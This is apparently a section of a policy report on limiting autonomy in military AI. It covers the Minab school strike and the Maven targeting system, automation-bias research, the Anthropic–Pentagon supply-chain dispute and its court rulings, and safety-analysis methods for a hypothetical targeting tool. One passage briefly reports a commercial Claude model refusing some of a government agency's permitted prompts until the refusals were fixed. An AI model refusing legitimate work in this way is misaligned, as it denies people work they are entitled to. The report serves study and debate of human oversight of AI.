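On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a precision strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses. Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

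The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) had assembled satellite images and verified videos that pointed to the United States. An early US damage assessment reached the same conclusion. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had committed a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Even so, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

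Accounts of what went wrong inside the targeting process come only from leaks and unnamed officials. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that critical databases carried warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

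Maven's part in the error is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and reduced staffing for preventing civilian harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates that finding. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts may all be true, since software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record.

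David Petraeus, the retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. If so, the strike complied with "human in the loop". It went wrong because the information was out of date. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources placed a school on the base, but reviewers who worked from the old file had little reason to doubt the target, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out. More time with the same file would not have helped them. The commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have known about the school, but unlike the reviewers, they reportedly had notice that the records were too old to rely on.

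The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. That seems a good use of software, because a program can compare a thousand sites with old and new imagery in a day, which twenty people can't do.

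### Time: minutes per target

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed them, so the staffing figure here is hypothetical. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock and did nothing else, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two reviewers had to agree on each target, each reviewer would have 14.4 minutes to assess it.

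| Workload for 20 reviewers on duty | One reviewer each | Two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals, spread evenly over 24 hours | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 500 proposals within four hours | 9.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 5,000 proposals in 24 hours, to find 1,000 worth striking | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 13,000 proposals over 38 days | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |

The last row uses the White House's count of targets struck, as cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Averaging over the whole campaign hides the busiest hours, when errors are most likely, and so makes the pace look more manageable than it was during those hours.

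Even the 28.8 minutes is 86 times the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. It is long enough to compare an image with a set of coordinates, but probably too short to order new imagery or find the analyst who last looked at the site. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the review windows in Iran were "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

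The calculation also assumes that reviewers first saw the targets on the day of the strike. Armies prepare target lists for the opening of a war long in advance, so reviewers may have had plenty of time to check the sites struck first. The danger with these targets is instead that a site has changed since someone approved it. Minab's records, for example, were reportedly years out of date. Requiring a minimum number of minutes per target would not address this problem.

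Requiring two approvals halves the time available for each review and may catch few additional errors. Linda Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task and found that the crews were no better at catching the automated aid's mistakes. A second reviewer probably helps more if they can't see the first reviewer's answer.

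### Competence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. A British military board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. It found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, and that missing communications equipment had cut the battery off from the wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had also focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms.

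Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. This was the battery that an operator brought to "ready" while it was in auto-fire mode, so no one decided to attack that aircraft. Only the Tornado case tests human approval, because a trained crew considered the machine's classification and accepted it, though the two cases are often told as one story.

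The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in the Iraq war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly three missile alarms in ten would have been false. To judge an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know how rare real attacks are as well as how the equipment works, and a crew that has trained mostly on real attacks will misjudge how rare they are.

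### Freedom to refuse

An officer has the authority to reject any proposed target but is under pressure to approve it. If the officer rejects a real rocket launcher, it may fire within the hour, and everyone will know who rejected it. A wrongly approved target may never be discovered, particularly if nobody assesses the strike afterwards. In Israel, according to the +972 source, superiors also judged staff by how many targets they produced.

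The reporting on Minab adds two pieces of inconclusive evidence. Senior commanders reportedly decided to bypass the database warnings, and a junior analyst would need unusual confidence to insist on a warning that a general had waived. Cohen also reports that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency was dismissed after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. CNN's sources connect the dismissal with the lack of a full intelligence review after Minab. They were talking about assessments made after a strike, and the order of events does not prove why the director was dismissed. Still, officers who saw the dismissal could reasonably conclude that reporting unwelcome findings would hurt their careers.

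### Whether people refuse when the machine is wrong

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave student volunteers a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag certain events, participants using it responded correctly to 59 percent of them, compared with 97 percent for participants without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

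Professional experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced people can miss more than half of them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct in 20 percent of cases and very experienced readers in 46 percent.

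In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After giving a first answer, many participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an algorithm, with varying descriptions of how well tested it was, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave reviewers more trusting of the algorithm than no course would.

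*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of images labeled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label for one of them and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

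Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public and Holbrook's group tested volunteers, whose decisions could not hurt anyone. Published experiments with serving targeting staff and fielded tools are rare, so the size of the effect in a real headquarters is uncertain. It could be smaller, because targeting staff know their sensors and take the stakes seriously. It could also be larger, since research cited by Bode shows that uncritical deference increases under high pressure and stress. Participants in both military studies also committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, whereas Ledger's officer sees the proposal first and so never forms an independent view that could conflict with it.

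### People also err without such tools

A defender of these tools can reply that even if human approval is a weak check, the old way of choosing targets was also bad. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. Ramos authorised the shot, and two US soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision.

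The reply is correct about the history, but it doesn't show that the new tools do better. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. The models have presumably improved since then, but outsiders cannot check the official claim that they now match people.

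Field evidence is also ambiguous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that introducing Maven's algorithms to Somalia in December 2017 reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect. A case from Syria in 2019 that Shabibi recounts shows why accurate detection isn't the same as a correct decision. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that US personnel had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were all farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

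An army could make a fair comparison without live strikes. It could take several hundred past cases in which it later learned the truth, including some with stale records, and assign them at random to analysts alone, software alone, or analysts with software. Each group would get the same evidence and the same time. The army would then count both wrong approvals and missed targets, since a group can avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

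A test of human approval would also have to count total harm, because the tools change how many decisions people make. If analysts working without software approve 100 targets and 10 percent are wrong, they cause 10 wrong strikes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, they cause 50. Whether the other 950 strikes justify those 50 depends on the purpose of the war and can't be determined from the error rate.

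Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". After Minab, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week. The third, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Either way, commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from the full review.

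### Conditions under which approval is a real check

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security already does this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as a site whose use has changed, and the system must be unable to turn them into a fire order. There must also be enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 9 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 56 to nearly 100 percent. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to 78 to 97 percent.

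The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject, is useful only alongside an independent audit of how many proposals are wrong. If a share *e* of proposals is wrong and reviewers reject a share *r*, then at least *e* − *r* of all proposals are both wrong and accepted. Of Ledger's 200 proposals, for instance, 20 were wrong and reviewers rejected four, so they accepted at least 16 wrong ones. An override rate above the error rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching the errors, because they may be rejecting correct proposals.

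An army should set the minimum review time by running trials that give reviewers different amounts of time and finding the point where more time stops helping them catch more errors. It also needs to cap their workload, or the queue will grow until a commander suspends the rule. A bored officer can still wait for the approval button to unlock without looking at anything, so the rule can't replace testing reviewers with planted errors.

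For Ledger, the ministry could add the following terms to the written limit. The numbers are invented.

| Premise | Condition for Ledger | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The map of inhabited buildings is less than 30 days old. Any waiver carries a named officer's signature. | Ledger's log |
| Time | The accept button unlocks after three minutes, and no officer receives more than 15 proposals an hour. | Ledger's log |
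| Competence | Every officer has trained on false alarms and knows Ledger's current error rate in the zone. | The ministry |
| Freedom to refuse | A superior who reverses a rejection signs for it, and the ministry counts the reversals. | The ministry |
| Refusal of wrong proposals | Officers reject at least 45 of 50 planted errors a month. | Testers outside the brigade |
| Error rate | Analysts audit 100 random proposals a month and assess one strike in ten afterwards. | Analysts outside the brigade |

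Safety analyses that treat the officer as a safeguard could also use these figures instead of an assumption. If officers catch only 30 of the 50 planted errors, the ministry should first cut the number of proposals, because more training will not help an officer who has no time to look. The brigade would then strike fewer targets, and its commander would object. In a week of heavy fighting, the commander might be right to accept more errors in exchange for speed, but somebody would have to make that decision openly, knowing the catch rate.

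## Limits set by companies, and commercial and reputational grounds

The company that makes Ledger could set some of Ledger's limits before the ministry sees the product. For instance, it could leave out the data link that carries fire orders, or refuse to sell to armies. Suppliers' methods of limiting autonomy differ mainly in whether they still work on a classified network, where the supplier usually can't see what its customers do.

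### How a supplier can limit its product

Companies can easily write limits into a usage policy, but enforcing them is hard. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. In the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic can't see military users' prompts. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

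If the same rule is in a signed contract, both sides must agree to change it, and the supplier can sue over a breach. For the supplier to discover a breach, the contract would also have to give someone with a security clearance the right to inspect the logs.

A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Such a limit works even when nobody monitors how the model is used, but it is imprecise. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. In targeting, a model that ranks 50 vehicles by threat also can't detect whether an officer will review the ranking or a program will pass it straight to the guns. Anthropic can't adjust a refusal after delivery, because it has no access to a deployed model. It would have to train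 a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using.

Leaving out a feature is often a more robust limit. If Ledger's maker never trains its image-recognition software on people, Ledger has no category for people that the brigade could switch on. The army could build the feature itself, but that takes data, engineers and time.

OpenAI relies on a similar approach. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why*, quotes Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, as writing that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, which Mulligan says prevents anyone from building them directly into weapons or sensors. This probably keeps the models out of drones that have to fly without a data link, but it does much less to keep them out of targeting,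 because a cloud model can still rank targets or direct drones over a network.

Refusing to sell is the only limit that needs no monitoring. The supplier then has no influence over whatever the army buys instead.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

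On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general rule, telling officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations.

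At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

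Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds, saying that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also accepted that military decisions belong to the department, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

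The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

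The Pentagon's official reasons are in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted the department "beyond the limitations imposed by law" and amounted to an operational veto. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

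Michael's best evidence was that Anthropic's negotiators had reportedly said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. Nobody can run missile defence that way, as the few seconds available to the USS Gravely show. But the call would matter only if the Pentagon wanted one of the two excluded uses, and it said publicly in February that it wanted neither. The two sides were therefore arguing more about who could change the rule later than about what Claude would do in the near future.

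One of Michael's own emails complicates the case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Section 3252, passed in 2010, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government was not known to have designated any American company under either law before.

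On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The same article cites The Washington Post's reporting that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

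The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The two courts then reached opposite results:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
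|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly insisting on a contract term count? | No, because Congress aimed the law at covert acts such as sabotage | Yes, because the supplier's motive is irrelevant |
| Free speech | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term, not for its views |
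| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording explains much of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied heavily on the posts by Trump and Hegseth and on Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

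The courts also treated the technical facts differently. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a deployed model, and in Lin's court the government stopped claiming that the company could switch Claude off mid-operation. The D.C. Circuit didn't find this decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon will need new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing. Amodei had given a related reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, the Pentagon has grounds both to distrust its supplier and to keep the model from selecting and engaging targets.

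Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether the two exclusions were wise. Both left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed. Neither ordered Anthropic to sell Claude without the exclusions. Using the Defense Production Act might have raised the question of whether the government could force Anthropic to do so, but Hegseth chose the designation instead.

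The D.C. Circuit did decide that the Pentagon may exclude a company that insists on a limit from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, some of which sell to the government. The trade group had supported Anthropic in court.

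Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a mission-critical tool keeps control over the tool's lawful military uses. This distinction has some merit, because an army that has built its planning around one model can't replace it quickly, so a supplier that keeps such control has more power than one that never sold the product. But Anthropic had disclosed both restrictions from the start, and the Pentagon had bought Claude with them in place.

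On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. So as of early December, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the one under section 3252 does not, though appeals could last for years.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said nobody could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound stricter than Anthropic's two exclusions. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and involved its own security-cleared staff.

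The contract language OpenAI published was weaker on weapons than the company's summary of it. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a human in the loop, so the clause may exclude very little. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy, so the clause leaves most of the limit to the customer. In June, the president directed the Pentagon in a memorandum to update the directive.

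OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal. Urwin reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to the deal an explicit ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. They also agreed that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract change to use the models. The published revisions dealt with surveillance and did not strengthen the clause on weapons.

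Google's limit lasted longer. In June 2018, after staff protested against its work on Maven, Google published principles pledging not to build AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote about global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. A year later, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified networks.

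None of these rules was a complete autonomy limit. Google's pledge ruled out a type of product without naming a function or a human role. Anthropic's exclusion of lethal autonomous warfare names both, but it sets no operating envelope, and it wouldn't cover a tool like Ledger even if the officers accepted every proposal within a second.

### Three grounds for a company's limit

A company may limit its product because the product isn't reliable enough for a use, because it thinks the use is wrong, or because the use would drive away customers or staff or damage its reputation. These grounds often overlap, and a company has good reason to present commercial or reputational concerns as concerns about reliability or ethics. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would persuade the company to lift the limit.

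| Stated reason or event | Ground | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons | Reliability | Good enough test results and safeguards |
| Anthropic: mass domestic surveillance conflicts with democratic values | The use is wrong | A different moral judgment, or perhaps better laws |
| Anthropic: dropping its limits would betray the purpose for which it was founded | The use is wrong, and probably reputation | A change in what the company stands for |
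| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons, after a staff protest | Stated as principle, but prompted by staff and reputation | Calmer staff or stronger rivals |
| OpenAI, March 2026: tighter surveillance terms after a backlash | Largely reputation | The public losing interest |

Amodei's reason for the weapons exclusion passes this test fairly well. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, which would make little sense if he objected to autonomous weapons as such. But he published no error rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell when Claude would be reliable enough. Without a published number, a company could also shift from reliability to either of the other grounds without anyone noticing.

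Anthropic's reputation clearly played some part in the dispute, though it's hard to say how much. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Shortly after the designation, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, noted in August that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a good reputation more valuable. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million its Pentagon agreement could have brought in. Few companies would take such a risk only for publicity, even if they underestimated it at first.

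### The argument against commercial and reputational grounds

The argument has four premises about limits that a company sets for commercial or reputational reasons: they respond to publicity rather than risk, the company loosens them under competitive pressure, it can change them overnight, and it is not accountable to the people its product harms. If all four are true, an army, a parliament or the public should not rely on such limits to keep autonomous systems safe.

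The evidence for the first premise is good. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms, which protect Americans who might be its customers or employees, but did not strengthen its weapons clause, which would mostly protect people abroad. Anthropic excluded use in weapons that act alone, the most notorious use of military AI. It permitted intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Claude was part of Maven during the Iran war. A wrong record that an overworked officer approves can kill as many people as a faulty autonomous weapon. A limit based on risk would also have covered how many proposals each officer reviews, but the public doesn't campaign about that. Still, some uses that attract publicity are also dangerous, such as a language model attacking targets by itself.

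Competition weakens a limit because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each of the four companies it negotiated with had a 75 percent chance of refusing a certain use, independently of the others. The chance that all four would refuse is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32 percent, so the Pentagon would still find a supplier about two times in three. But the companies don't decide independently. The staff petition was an attempt to make them refuse together, while the designation gives each of them a reason to accept the use. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

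A refusal can still cause delay. Until the dispute, Claude was the only one of the four companies' models that the Pentagon could use on classified networks, and even Trump's order allowed six months to replace it. A delay that long has some value if somebody uses it to test the replacement or write a better rule.

Companies can change their pledges overnight, but limits written into contracts are harder to change. Google needed nobody's consent to delete a promise that had stood for more than six years. To loosen a contract term, the supplier and the customer must both agree, though that gives little protection when the customer is asking for the looser term, as the Pentagon was. The limit would be better protected if a third party, such as a regulator, also had to consent or at least be notified.

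Companies are weakest on accountability. The people who live near Ledger's zone are not its maker's customers, have no rights under its contract, and may not even know the contract exists. A company answers to its shareholders and buyers, who might punish it for an embarrassing strike, but only if journalists learn of the strike and can connect it to the product. Much of this is also true of a foreign army, so it isn't a reason to prefer the brigade's judgment to the company's, but it is a reason to give neither the final say.

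A limit set for commercial or reputational reasons can still be a good one. If Ledger's maker leaves out a target category for people only because it fears bad headlines, Ledger still won't propose people as targets. But the maker's motive affects how long the limit will last and what it will cover, so the argument is about how far others should rely on the limit.

### What suppliers can say in reply

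Suppliers often know a model's weaknesses best. Anthropic trained Claude and studies how it fails, so a buyer who ignored its warning would take a serious risk. But Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude or under what conditions. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. A sensible limit would draw on knowledge of both the model and its use, which requires the supplier to share its evidence of failures and the military to report what happens in the field.

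A supplier may also refuse to take part. It needs no electoral mandate to do so, so Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" doesn't apply to a company that declines to sell. The complaint is more convincing when a company sells and then wants to approve exceptions by phone. Anthropic's two exclusions fall between these cases. They were fixed terms that the Pentagon could read before it signed, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say in operations.

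The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage this kind of openness. If a written restriction can lead to a designation, a cautious supplier has reason to sell without restrictions, or not to sell at all. It might also put its limits into the model's training and say little about them, which would make them much harder to inspect and argue about than written exclusions. The government told Lin that it feared a supplier would do this, secretly altering its model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

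The best reply is that the law has gaps. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy allows them after review. Amodei pointed to a similar gap in surveillance law, which lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit where there are few legal restrictions, and for a few months Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than anything Congress had passed. The dispute also brought the question to public attention, and members of Congress have since introduced bills on it.

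This is a reason to value a supplier's refusal as a temporary measure, but not to leave the limits to suppliers, because the same freedom that lets a supplier refuse allowed Google to drop its pledge and would allow Anthropic to drop its exclusions.

### How companies do on the five tests

Ledger's maker would do well on one part of the first test, knowledge of the system. It would know, for example, that Ledger confuses combine harvesters with rocket launchers in low light, but not that the brigade's officers are on their third night without sleep.

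A company's incentives depend heavily on its size. Anthropic had many other customers and could survive losing the Pentagon's business. If the ministry is Ledger's only buyer, Ledger's maker can hardly insist on anything. An army that wants honest warnings from small suppliers should therefore pay them for reporting faults, or at least promise not to end their contracts for doing so.

A company has a legitimate claim to decide what it will build and sell, but not to decide for the public how the country's army fights. This favours limits the company can state in advance and apply to its own product, such as "daylight only" for Ledger, over limits that require its consent during operations.

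Fairly modest changes in law could improve accountability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from many lawsuits over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The last condition usefully encourages disclosure, but a supplier that has given its warning may still owe nothing to a family near Ledger's zone.

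A supplier can enforce its limits only through what it builds into a product or leaves out, unless the customer lets it see how the product is used. Ledger's maker could ask for a monthly count of proposals, rejections and waivers, with locations and images removed. The ministry could provide that without revealing any operation, and the company would learn whether officers were using Ledger within its terms. If the ministry refused, the company would have to decide whether to keep selling a product whose limits it couldn't check.

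## Limits derived from safety analysis

Ledger's written limit contains several figures, such as the ten minutes for which an acceptance lasts and the 500 metres between a target and the nearest inhabited building. Safety engineers try to derive such figures rather than choose ones that sound cautious, as the ministry could have done. They start from the harm a system could do, work out how it could happen, and allow the system only as much freedom as the evidence supports. Anyone who finds the resulting limit too tight or too loose can then say which step is wrong, which isn't possible with an arbitrary figure.

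### The US system-safety standard

The US Department of Defense sets out its general method for safety analysis in *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers both hardware and software when the contract requires it. A ministry could therefore apply it to a tool like Ledger, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover.

The method deals with mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Shelling a tractor because Ledger misidentified it as a rocket launcher is a mishap. But if a commander attacks a real launcher and knowingly accepts that a farmer nearby may die, the death is harder to call unintentional, and the standard has no method for weighing it against the value of the launcher.

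Suppose Ledger's ministry uses the standard. Its engineers first name the hazard, in this case Ledger marking a civilian vehicle as a military one. They then rate how severe the result could be. A single death or a loss of $10 million puts a hazard in the highest category, catastrophic, so Ledger's hazard belongs there. The lower categories are critical (for example, a permanent partial disability), marginal (an injury that causes a lost day of work) and negligible.

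For a mechanical part, the engineers would now estimate how often it fails. The Department of Defense considers this "difficult at best" for a single software function, because past failures of other software are a poor guide. It uses the software's degree of control instead, and sorts software into five control categories. Category and severity together give a criticality index, where 1 demands the most work:

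| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nobody can detect a fault and safely step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
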